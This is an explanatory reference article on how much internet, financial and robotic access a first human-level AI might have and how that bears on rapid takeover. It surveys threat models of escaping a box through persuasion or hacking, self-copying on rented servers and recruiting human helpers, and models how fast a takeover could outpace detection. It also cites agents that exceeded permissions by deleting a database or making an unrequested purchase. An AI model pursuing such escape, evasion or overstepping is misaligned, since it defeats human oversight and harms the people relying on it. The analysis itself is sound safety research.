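# Whether the first human-level AI will have broad internet and robotic access, and what that means for the risk of rapid takeover

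## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. The idea is about as old as computing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced some version of it. According to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, efforts to deal with the risk have mostly concentrated on how capable AI systems might become and how inclined they might be to misbehave. The danger may also depend on a system's reach, meaning everything it can affect at a given moment, directly or through people. A program with an email account,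 a credit card and a fleet of delivery robots has far more reach than the same program on a disconnected computer with a single reader.

People often run two questions about reach together. One is a prediction: when somebody first builds an AI as capable as a person, will it be able to use the internet, robots, weapons and money? The other is a conditional: supposing that it can, how likely is a takeover, and how fast would it go? Someone could be certain that developers will connect their systems to everything and still think a takeover would take decades. Someone else could think a connected system would be lethal, and expect developers to keep it offline for exactly that reason. Written as a sum over the possible settings, from a sealed room to an automated economy, the overall risk is:

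P(rapid takeover) = Σ P(setting) × P(rapid takeover, given that setting)

A record of what companies have connected their models to is evidence about the first factor. A study of what an AI could do with a hijacked factory is evidence about the second, but even an alarming result wouldn't show whether the AI will get access to a factory.

### Human-level AI, takeover and takeoff

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person can. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean something close to this, but they disagree about whether physical tasks count. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and deliberately left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure cognitive rather than physical ability. A definition common in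 expert surveys, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), instead requires an AI to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person does. Many professions, such as nursing and cooking, involve physical work, so an AI could hardly meet that standard without operating machines, and the prediction about robots would be true more or less by definition. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "physical AGI", for a system that acts reliably in the physical world and solves unfamiliar problems there as well as capable humans do. If "human-level" covers only intellectual tasks, whether the first such AI will have access to robots remains an open question.

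Takeover is narrower than loss of control, the term that most policy documents use. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This includes many outcomes short of takeover. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports, and people eventually take the systems offline. That would be a disaster but not a takeover, because the AI would not have come to rule. Takeover also doesn't require human extinction. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI risk, wrote in January 2026 that AI systems might keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She also said she found it confusing what counts as takeover. The question is confusing because "lasting control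 against people's will" has clear cases at both ends and many unclear ones in between.

A takeover is rapid if it is complete before people can notice it and respond effectively. Because this definition depends on how fast people can respond, a takeover spread over two years could qualify if it were concealed. An obvious takeover lasting two weeks might not, if armies and network engineers had time to act.

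Takeoff, as distinct from takeover, is the period in which AI goes from human-level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises, slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. He models takeoff as a single ratio.

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

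Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Reach can speed improvement both by raising optimisation power and by lowering recalcitrance. An AI that earns money can pay for more work on itself, and one that can buy hardware has an easy way to improve. Takeoff concerns ability and takeover concerns control, and either could happen without the other. An AI cut off from the outside world might become far cleverer than any living person without taking control, and a great many copies of a human-level AI might take control without getting any cleverer.

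### Affordances, permissions and a ladder of reach

An affordance is a resource or channel an AI can act through, such as an email account. However well a model writes, it cannot email a stranger without one. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in certain ways. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI that has access to a social media site and may read posts there but not publish any.

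Limits on an AI's permissions fail more easily than limits on its affordances. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code, and a shopping task in which OpenAI's agent Operator was asked only to find the cheapest option but bought it. In both cases the AI had the affordance but lacked the permission. A limit that exists only as an instruction doesn't reduce what an AI is able to do, so it works only if the AI complies.

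Reach comes in degrees, and five steps cover most of the range:

1. Answers read by a few people. The AI produces text and affects the world only through what its readers then do.
2. Read-only internet. It can look things up for itself but cannot post, buy or log in.
3. Accounts, code and money online. It can send messages, run programs on rented computers, pay for things and hire people.
4. Control of machines. It operates robots, vehicles, laboratory instruments or weapons.
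5. Control of the factories that make machines. It can replace and multiply the robots it works with and the chips it runs on.

An AI need not gain these levels of access in order. Software that runs a welding line, for example, controls machines but may have no web access. Some steps also add more than others. Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI given free access to the internet would learn a lot very quickly by reading. A participant in the reading group objected that such a system would surely have read most of the internet on its way to human level. If so, read-only access would mainly add recent news, and access to accounts and money would add more.

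*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) has a scale similar to this ladder. It grades an AI from E.0 to E.5 by how much the AI can change its surroundings (from observing only to near-complete control) and whether those surroundings are simulated, mediated by people, or physical. An AI with slight powers over physical objects gets E.3, the same grade as one with moderate powers that must work through people. An AI that trades shares or rents servers by itself doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of surroundings, because it neither works through people nor moves objects. The ladder above therefore gives online accounts and money their own step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that the same underlying model can rank very differently depending on the tools its users attach to it. This applies to any such scale, so each step strictly describes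 a deployment, and one model can be on several steps at once.

The factory step needs the most explaining because so much depends on it. Cotra calls its end point a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, mines and robots that keep them going, that could continue copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died. AIs that knew how to run the whole chain could still fall short of this if people had kept the building and repair of power stations for themselves. A later post on Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes three grades on the way to that point. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce at least some output without any people. Farming has not reached it, because removing the people would currently cut output by 100%, even with tractors. A sector reaches parity when losing the AIs would slow it more than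 losing the humans, and supremacy when output would rise if the humans left.

### Given reach and acquired reach

Given reach is the access that developers or users give an AI, and acquired reach is the access it obtains for itself, for instance by stealing a password. Bengio and colleagues include both in one of their conditions for loss of control, which is that people deploy AI where it has "or can gain" the access to cause harm.

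*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) responds to the common argument that AI is no threat because people will keep it contained, and describes three ways containment could fail. First, the AI might escape by persuading someone to let it out or by exploiting a security flaw. Second, its owners might release it because competitors are doing so, because they think confinement is wrong, because they believe the system is safe, or because they are losing a war and will try anything. Third, the AI might stay confined but end up in charge because people have become used to acting on its advice without checking it. Escape is acquired reach and release is given reach. The third case is harder to classify, because the AI officially only answers questions but can act through everyone who follows its answers automatically.

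Access gained through persuasion is also hard to classify. If an AI manipulates a user into opening a cloud account for it, it seems more sensible to call this acquired reach, even though the user handed the account over, because the AI brought it about and nobody had planned it.

How much an AI's initial access matters depends on how hard it is to gain more. If it is easy, the starting level hardly matters, because a clever system whose output is read by only a few people will soon have accounts, then money, then machines. If it is hard, the decisions of developers and users limit what the AI can reach, and a record of those decisions is among the best evidence available.

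### Two cases

Suppose a laboratory builds its first human-level AI as a boxed AI, one that runs on isolated computers and can affect the world only through narrow, supervised outputs. The computers are in a locked building with no network cable leading out. Half a dozen employees type in questions, such as how to design a battery, and a colleague reads every answer before anyone acts on it. The AI learns about the outside world only from its training data and the files staff bring in. It has no accounts and controls no machines. If the battery design looks good, people build it in their own factories at the usual human pace.

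Now suppose a company sells the same model as an agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Customers connect it to their inboxes, code and payment systems. One customer uses it to run a warehouse, and another uses it to run a chemistry laboratory. Thousands of copies work at once, and nobody reads most of what they do. They can rent more computing power within a budget, and they can direct robots or hire people online to do physical work. This is a broad-access setting, in which an AI can use the internet, run code, spend money and operate machines.

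### Why "first" is hard to date

There may be no recognisable first human-level AI, though both cases assume there will be. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same as a personal opinion. Neither named a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Test scores do not settle the question either, because how close a model looks to human level depends partly on what its testers connect it to. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

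The deeper problem is that AI systems' abilities are uneven. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in 2025 on ten equally weighted abilities, it got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, for a total of 57%. That score is now out of date, but newer models are still uneven. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. As of December 2026, models surpass experts at some intellectual work, but general-purpose models that control robots are still slow and clumsy. The essay *understanding and tracking developments in robotics* describes current AI systems as "bottlenecked by their need for human hands".

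People who define human-level AI differently will date it to different years. Cotra thinks that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can double or triple the forecast. People who think the first human-level AI already exists can look up what today's models have access to, and developers were giving models internet access well before anyone called them human-level. People who are waiting for a system that can also wire a house still have to forecast what access it will have.

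### Ability and motive

Reach can lead to a takeover only if some AI would attempt one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, distinguishes controlling an AI's options from controlling its motivations. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover. Reach affects an AI's options, so both questions about reach concern what an AI could do and leave open whether any AI would want to take over.

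The separation is not complete. In Carlsmith's account, an AI compares its best rogue plan with its best ordinary one, considering the chance of success. An AI with many easy routes to power could choose takeover even if it only weakly preferred it, and could avoid any route it objected to. An AI with only one narrow, risky route would need a much stronger reason to try.

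## The argument that danger depends on what an AI can reach

An AI's routes to power depend partly on its abilities and partly on its circumstances. In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) separates the two with a thought experiment. Scientific knowledge makes a modern person far more capable than anyone alive in the Stone Age, but Ngo very much doubts that one modern person, sent back with only that knowledge, could take over the world. If he is right, a large intellectual lead isn't enough for conquest, and anyone who predicts an AI takeover has to explain what else the AI would have.

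### The visitor to the Stone Age

Ngo thinks the visitor would fail largely because of being "deployed" in a very constrained way. The visitor could be in only one place at a time, could not travel or send messages quickly, could easily die in an accident, and would have little infrastructure to use. Most of these limits don't apply to software. Training a modern AI takes much more computing power than running it, so a company that can afford to train one can afford to run many copies. The copies can work in different places and exchange messages almost instantly, and losing one hardly matters. Ngo expects that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could use an internet connection to buy or hack enough hardware to run thousands of copies of itself. He argues that people should then think of it as a second species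 rather than a single machine.

The analogy leaves out the visitor's physical advantage. The visitor has hands and could make stone tools on the first day, while a thousand copies of an AI in a data centre can't change a fuse and depend on people to keep the power on. The AI that Ngo describes duplicating itself is also a superintelligence. A human-level AI would be less certain to succeed at breaking into servers. It might rent them to run its copies, but somebody may question the bills.

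Ngo argues that more intelligent agents can gain power by coordinating on a large scale and by inventing new technology, both of which helped humans take control of the world. If misaligned AIs became much better at these things than people and well-behaved AIs together, they would probably gather more resources, unless something constrained them or they failed to cooperate. But Ngo also sees reason for hope, because taking over the world is very hard. People in power usually act when they see their position eroding, and they may find solutions that nobody can think of while the danger is still abstract.

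Ngo names four factors that would affect the outcome: how fast AI develops, how well people can see what AI systems are thinking, how well people coordinate, and how tightly developers constrain deployment. Developers could, for example, run an AI on secure hardware and let it take only pre-approved actions such as answering questions. Ngo thinks this would be significantly safer but also less likely in a competitive market. He finds it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI assistant on their phone. One reader replied that people would be in active conflict rather than just failing to coordinate, and would enlist AIs as allies and remove constraints on purpose.

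### Managing reach without agreement on ability

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, turns the same idea into advice for governments and companies. It focuses on an AI's circumstances because researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI escape control, which smaller skills make up those abilities, and how much of any of them is too much. Some researchers think an AI would need to be able to copy itself, for instance, and others don't. Companies' warning thresholds differ too. One of Anthropic's is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while one of Google DeepMind's is whether AI has substantially sped up AI development. There is also no agreed way to add up several abilities that each fall a little short. A company can much more easily check an AI's circumstances, such as whether it has a cloud account.

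Stix and colleagues' framework has three parts. One is deployment context, the combination of a task and the place where an AI does it. An army might use one AI to transcribe old documents and another to help choose targets. Both work in the same environment, but only the second deployment is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues call a deployment high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe damage and if complexity and lack of time would help it spread. Their initial list includes critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

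The other two parts are affordances and permissions. An AI's affordances partly determine how close it can get to the limit of its abilities. Some affordances also lead to others. An AI that can create cloud accounts and manage login credentials can assign itself more resources or raise its own privileges, which an AI with only an email account can't do directly. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task needs each affordance and what else that affordance would make possible, then keeping permissions to the minimum. Permission to run any code on a machine deserves particular care, because the AI can then act without its user knowing. They also warn that a future AI might talk poorly informed users into granting it more permissions.

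Bengio and colleagues also say that the likelihood and severity of a loss of control depend heavily on where and how people deploy AI. They too use cloud computing as an example, since an AI that can obtain computers can run copies of itself on them. They add that the organisations deploying AI are under pressure to cut safeguards, including limits on access.

Because of this pressure, Stix and colleagues expect their own advice to stop working eventually. They think society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get, enough resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. People might bring this about by misjudging a system, accepting more risk for more usefulness, or trying to keep up with competitors. An AI might also bring it about by getting around its restrictions. The trigger could be misalignment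 or what they call a pure malfunction. As an example of a malfunction, they cite older GPT models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one very rare string of characters.

Even if researchers solved misalignment, the argument goes, nobody could rule out malfunctions, so every deployment would be "a roll of the dice". Whether disaster becomes nearly certain depends on how the odds change over time. Suppose each year of vulnerability carried a fixed 1% chance of disaster. The chance of getting through a century without one would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it would keep falling towards zero. If better safeguards halved the yearly risk every year, from the same 1%, the chance of never having a disaster would settle at about 98%. It is harder to show that malfunctions won't become much rarer than to show that they will always be possible.

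A malfunction is also an unlikely cause of takeover in particular, because a takeover requires sustained and competent action.

### Capability and power

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break down the gap between being clever and being powerful. Besides cognitive ability, they consider how far a system acts without supervision, what resources it can use, which decisions people have delegated to it, and how it is connected to other systems. They write the relationship as a function:

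Effective power = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c is cognitive ability, a is autonomy, r is access to resources, d is delegated authority, k is coordination and coupling with other systems, and η is the surrounding environment, including institutions and controls. Nobody can calculate anything with this formula, because Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately leave F unspecified. They also don't assume that more of any one factor always adds risk. The formula still shows that a test score reveals little about risk, since it measures only c. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that formal authority and practical power can differ. A system may have technical access to things it isn't authorised to use, or may influence the person who holds the authority.

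In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a more optimistic conclusion from a similar distinction. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because of better knowledge and tools. This is close to Ngo's thought experiment, in which the visitor keeps the knowledge but loses the tools.

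Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared sequence as two steps, in which greater capability gives an AI more power and more power leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that an extremely powerful AI would have good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent the first step by withholding power from AI.

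Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor suggest are familiar from other kinds of engineering. "Least privilege", a rule from computer security that Stix and colleagues also recommend, gives each program only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor see only a limited role for having a person approve every action, because they argue that usually either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the firm loses business to a less careful rival.

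Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to withhold power from AI largely out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. An AI would have to prove reliable at less critical work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the field, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber sold its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a few companies in one industry where failures are easy to see. An AI that behaved well only until it had enough power would also seem reliable at less critical work. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, although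 armies may have strong reasons to grant access early.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, and that the most important of these are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their hospitals arranging it, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. These figures show how quickly people come to rely on AI's answers, but they are weaker evidence of whether people will let it act alone, since a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still writes the prescription. The AI Futures Project concedes that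 industry has more barriers, especially where adoption means building robots and refitting factories.

The AI Futures Project also objects that control will stop working as AI improves. Ordinary computer security assumes an opponent with limited skill and patience. A good password stops most criminals, but it wouldn't stop Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, to which the AI Futures Project compares a hostile superintelligence. The group agrees that control suits the early stage, when AI is close to human level, and says it could give people time to find something better. The two camps are therefore closer on the first human-level AI than the titles of their essays suggest. They disagree mainly about how long that stage will last. The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect its role in AI research to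 grow gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor later described a limit to their own case. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that attackers don't have to wait for the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would delay attackers by only a few months. A company that keeps its own AI away from power can't stop somebody else from giving a similar model broad access. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, for example finding and fixing security flaws in hospitals and power grids before attackers exploit them. This would make it harder for any AI to gain reach, whoever was running it.

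### How long a takeover would take, and how long people would need

The following test is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A takeover is rapid if

time to acquire missing reach + time to use it < time to detect + time to respond

All times are in days from the AI's first attempt to take over. "Using" reach means turning it into lasting control. The example is one human-level AI in the two cases described earlier. It is either boxed in a laboratory or working for customers as thousands of copies that already have accounts, money and some machines.

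| | Boxed | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire missing reach | 700 | 20 |
| Use it | 60 | 60 |
| **AI's total** | **760** | **80** |
| Detect | 30 | 45 |
| Respond | 1 | 60 |
| **People's total** | **31** | **105** |

In the box, the AI spends most of its time acquiring reach. It has to get out, earn or steal money and gain control of machines, while its keepers need only one day to switch it off. Even if it acquired reach twice as fast, it would still need 410 days, far more than the 31 people need to stop it. With broad access, acquiring reach takes only 20 days, and the AI spends most of its time using what it has. Responding is now the slowest step for people, because the copies run on many companies' computers and customers depend on them. The takeover is rapid, but the AI finishes only 25 days before people could stop it. If better monitoring cut detection from 45 days to 15, people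 would need 75 days in all and could stop the takeover.

The boxed result depends on somebody noticing the attempt. Suppose the AI escaped in secret, nobody noticed until day 720, and the response then took 60 days because the AI had spread. People would need 780 days to respond and the AI would need 760 to take over, so even this slow takeover would count as rapid.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene. Automatic limits can shorten this sequence by acting before anybody understands what is wrong. It can take longer when an organisation depends on the system. Even with every right to switch the system off, the organisation may hesitate if it has no other way to keep a hospital or a payment network running.

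Nobody knows any of these times, so each term would be a range of possible values. The useful quantity would be the probability that the AI's total is smaller, given that it makes an attempt. The terms also affect one another, since hiding takes the AI time and hurrying makes it easier to notice.

### Substitutes and observers

Reach can make up for a lack of intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system of limited ability can have serious effects if it is widely deployed or does a critical job. Many systems built on the same model may also make the same mistake at once without coordinating. Such a mistake seems more likely to cause an accident than a takeover, but similar reasoning applies to takeover. An AI of ordinary human ability that already ran a country's ports, payment systems and police drones would need less cunning to take over than a brilliant AI with no access to outside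 systems.

Intelligence can also make up for a lack of reach. Carlsmith observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Under that assumption, its initial access hardly matters, and some writers think a single conversation would be enough. A system too weak to carry out a plan could not take over even with broad access, unless people had already given it control of nearly everything. Reach therefore matters most for systems between these extremes. The first human-level AI would probably be in this range, although thousands of fast copies working together might not stay there for long.

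Greater reach can also make an AI easier to catch. A bank can see the AI's payments, a cloud company can see how many servers it rents, and people who receive its emails can complain, whereas only a handful of people read what a boxed AI writes. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extra resources can improve monitoring and recovery, and Stix and colleagues suggest that some small failures may be warnings of larger ones. Ngo thought it would be much easier for people to agree on precautions if weaker systems misbehaved in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. A laboratory that kept its AI in a box for years and then connected it to everything at once would miss these warnings, and could be in more danger than one that had extended access gradually.

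More observers help only if they notice problems and act on them. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Labelling data is very different from watching for a takeover, but the result is a reason not to assume that every user would act as a safeguard.

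Ngo raises the harder problem that an AI might realise at the same moment that it could betray its supervisors and that betrayal wouldn't work yet. It would then give no sign in its behaviour, and the first visible attempt would come from an AI that expected to succeed. Any early warnings would come mostly from systems that had misjudged their chances.

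## The argument that an internet connection or a conversation is enough

Some writers on AI risk think an AI's starting access hardly matters, because a capable enough system would soon gain the rest through an internet connection, or even through one person it could talk to. The strong form of this argument concerns superintelligence, while a weaker form concerns an enormous number of copies of an AI no cleverer than a skilled person.

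### From a network connection to physical technology

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gave the best-known strong version of this argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He describes an AI that starts with a network connection and no body. It designs components that commercial laboratories will make to order, then gets at least one person to assemble them, through payment or deception. The components form a crude microscopic machine that builds better ones, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of making things atom by atom.

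Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week once the AI could solve the design problem. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week, and he expected it to find a better plan than his. In his account, the AI's main aim is "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world quickly and on a large scale. Until it has that, it must wait for couriers and technicians. Afterwards, events move at the AI's speed, and people are too slow to respond.

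In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom divided a takeover into four phases. First, human programmers do most of the work of improving the AI. Second, the AI becomes better at AI design than they are and improves itself, gaining skills such as strategy, hacking and persuasion. Third, it prepares covertly by hiding its abilities, escaping any confinement, and acquiring computers, money and helpers. Fourth, it is strong enough to act openly. In this sequence the AI is already superintelligent when it has to escape, so confinement is just one of several obstacles and probably not the hardest.

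The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), was surprised that Bostrom spent less than three pages on how a takeover might concretely work. Bostrom had warned readers not to dwell on the details, since a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could. That is a fair answer to someone who has refuted one particular route, but a weaker one to objections that apply to every route, such as the time it takes to build things. Similarly, we can know that a chess program will beat any human from the usual starting position without predicting its moves, but it would lose if it started with only its king.

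*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), relies more on people and less on exotic technology. It argues that an AI isn't trapped on its owner's servers if it can talk to users, because it can pay, trick, blackmail or ask them to help, much as crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. An AI that could use the internet directly could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can. It might also take control of robots by hacking or persuasion, or a company might put it in charge of a fleet of them. That last possibility is a prediction that people will give an AI access to robots, and it doesn't show that an AI could acquire them on its own.

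In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also asked readers how an AI might get from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources, preferably with technology that ordinary scientists expected within 15 years. Some suggested a very successful business, or a chain of break-ins in which each computer yielded passwords to others. One thought an AI that feared discovery might be willing to wait 50 years. A sceptic replied with a parody set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone and ends up handling the accounts of every big company. The sceptic objected that such stories assume only the AI has the technology it uses.

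### Talking a way out of a box

The most extreme claim is that conversation alone would free a boxed AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate this with a role-play in which he played an AI sealed inside a computer and another person played a gatekeeper with the power to let it out. The two typed messages in a private chat for at least two hours. He played against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and agreed to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if he failed. Both men had doubted that any words could persuade them, but both let him out.

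After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules. The AI player can't offer real bribes, make real threats or trick the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought people who read a transcript would say that they would have resisted. He has said only that he used no clever trick and "did it the hard way".

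He later played three more games for higher stakes, after people began offering him thousands of dollars. He won one, lost the next two and stopped, so his record as the AI is three wins in five. Other players have had mixed results too. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported a game against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* confirms that Tuxedage won that game but reports losses in both follow-up games, against the two people who had bid the most to play. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a more recent account by a gatekeeper who gave in.

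The games show that text alone can persuade at least some people who had firmly resolved to refuse, but they provide little evidence of how often this would happen. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came in the last three games, when more money was at stake. This might mean that people resist better when they have something to lose, though there was a 3 in 10 chance of both losses falling in those games even if the stakes made no difference. The players also volunteered, and because the winning arguments were kept secret, nobody else can tell whether they would work on a trained guard.

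Some of the rules help the AI player. A gatekeeper can't consult colleagues, and if he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply declare that it has provided one that works. Other rules help the gatekeeper, who has to hold out for only a couple of hours against another human. The stakes are also unrealistic in both directions. A real gatekeeper would have much more to fear from a mistake, but might also have a dying relative whom the AI could really save. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One person who released the AI in such a game still supported boxing, and expected it to work better on systems only modestly beyond human ability.

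Yudkowsky also suggested a version in which the AI would have to convince a committee, which would be closer to how a careful laboratory might work, but he said he didn't have time to run it. This version would still test only persuasion, and a real AI might look for a flaw in the software instead.

### What an AI could work out without experiments

In Yudkowsky's account, the AI relies mostly on thinking. He dramatised this in a short story in which humanity is the boxed mind, running on a computer operated by slow, rather dim aliens. The humans work out a good deal about the aliens' physics from a few images, persuade them to allow internet access, and trick one of them into assembling the first machines. After the two sides start talking, this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. Yudkowsky's moral was that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence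 efficiently, so a much better mind could learn far more through a narrow channel. But the humans in the story have a very generous amount of time, with a speed advantage of about 60 billion, compared with the million in his 2008 chapter.

The blogger titotal, who works in computational physics, disputes how far thought can go. An AI with internet access could look up the laws of physics on Wikipedia, so it wouldn't need to deduce them from images. The trouble comes in applying them. To describe the electrons in a material exactly, a computer has to keep track of every combination of positions they could be in. With N electrons, and space divided into K points along each of its three dimensions, the description has this many terms:

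K^(3N)

For a salt crystal with 28 electrons and only 10 points per dimension, that comes to 10^84, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, and the better ones take longer. Titotal's example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which matters for solar cells and LED lights. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons under a crude method and with the fourth power under a more accurate one. If the crude method takes a minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer, the times are roughly these:

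| Electrons | Crude method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even a careful version of the accurate method was off by 11% on the band gap of zinc oxide. Errors like that matter in designing a machine that has to work the first time.

Titotal divided a later version of Yudkowsky's plan into five steps and estimated a more than 99% chance that at least one would be impossible without extensive experiments. Titotal calls this figure a guess, and it applies only to that plan. Titotal doesn't claim that takeover is impossible, and expects that a real AI would choose some other method. But experiments would slow almost any plan based on new technology. The AI would have to buy equipment, hire staff and wait for deliveries, and it would make mistakes however clever it was. Each test would also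 give people another chance to notice what it was doing.

Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the way proteins fold. Yudkowsky says they went rather quiet after AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, did this very well. Titotal replies that predicting a protein's shape is much easier than predicting how a novel machine made of proteins will behave. A superintelligence might discover better approximations for the machine's behavior too. Titotal accepts that machine learning or quantum computers could help, but says nobody can assume that a fast enough method exists.

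In a similar argument with a reader of Understanding AI, Lee held that every simulation leaves something out, and that only a physical test can show whether the omission matters. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification. The reader replied that engineers can get a skyscraper right without first building several that fall down, because they rely on what earlier tests have taught them. An AI could do the same with all the data people have already recorded, and its own tests would only have to be few and fast enough to keep it ahead of its opponents. The skyscraper argument seems right for familiar technology. It is much less persuasive for molecular nanotechnology, the fastest route in the strong form of the argument, because nobody has built the earlier machines that would have supplied the data.

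### Human helpers and maintainers

Lee accepts in his essay that AI may become superintelligent and may improve itself very quickly. But he doubts that its intelligence would give it control, because control also takes workers, infrastructure and natural resources. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that an atomic bomb might be possible, but he couldn't build one alone. Building it took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use it. An AI with a brilliant idea for a weapon would need the same sort of help, and might also lose control of the result to its helpers.

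Lee thinks the AI would struggle to recruit people. People are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker, and they tend to trust old friends and people they have met. An AI might trick some gullible people into sending money. But for a big project it would need co-conspirators who worked for months or years without telling their families, and Lee finds it hard to imagine an AI inspiring that kind of loyalty.

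In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users. When OpenAI turned it off, a great many users demanded it back, even though the model hadn't been trying to build a following. In another case, an AI caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. People can clearly become attached to a chatbot without meeting it in person, which counts against part of Lee's argument. But complaining to a company or walking to a parade takes little effort, and neither case shows that people would keep a dangerous secret for a year.

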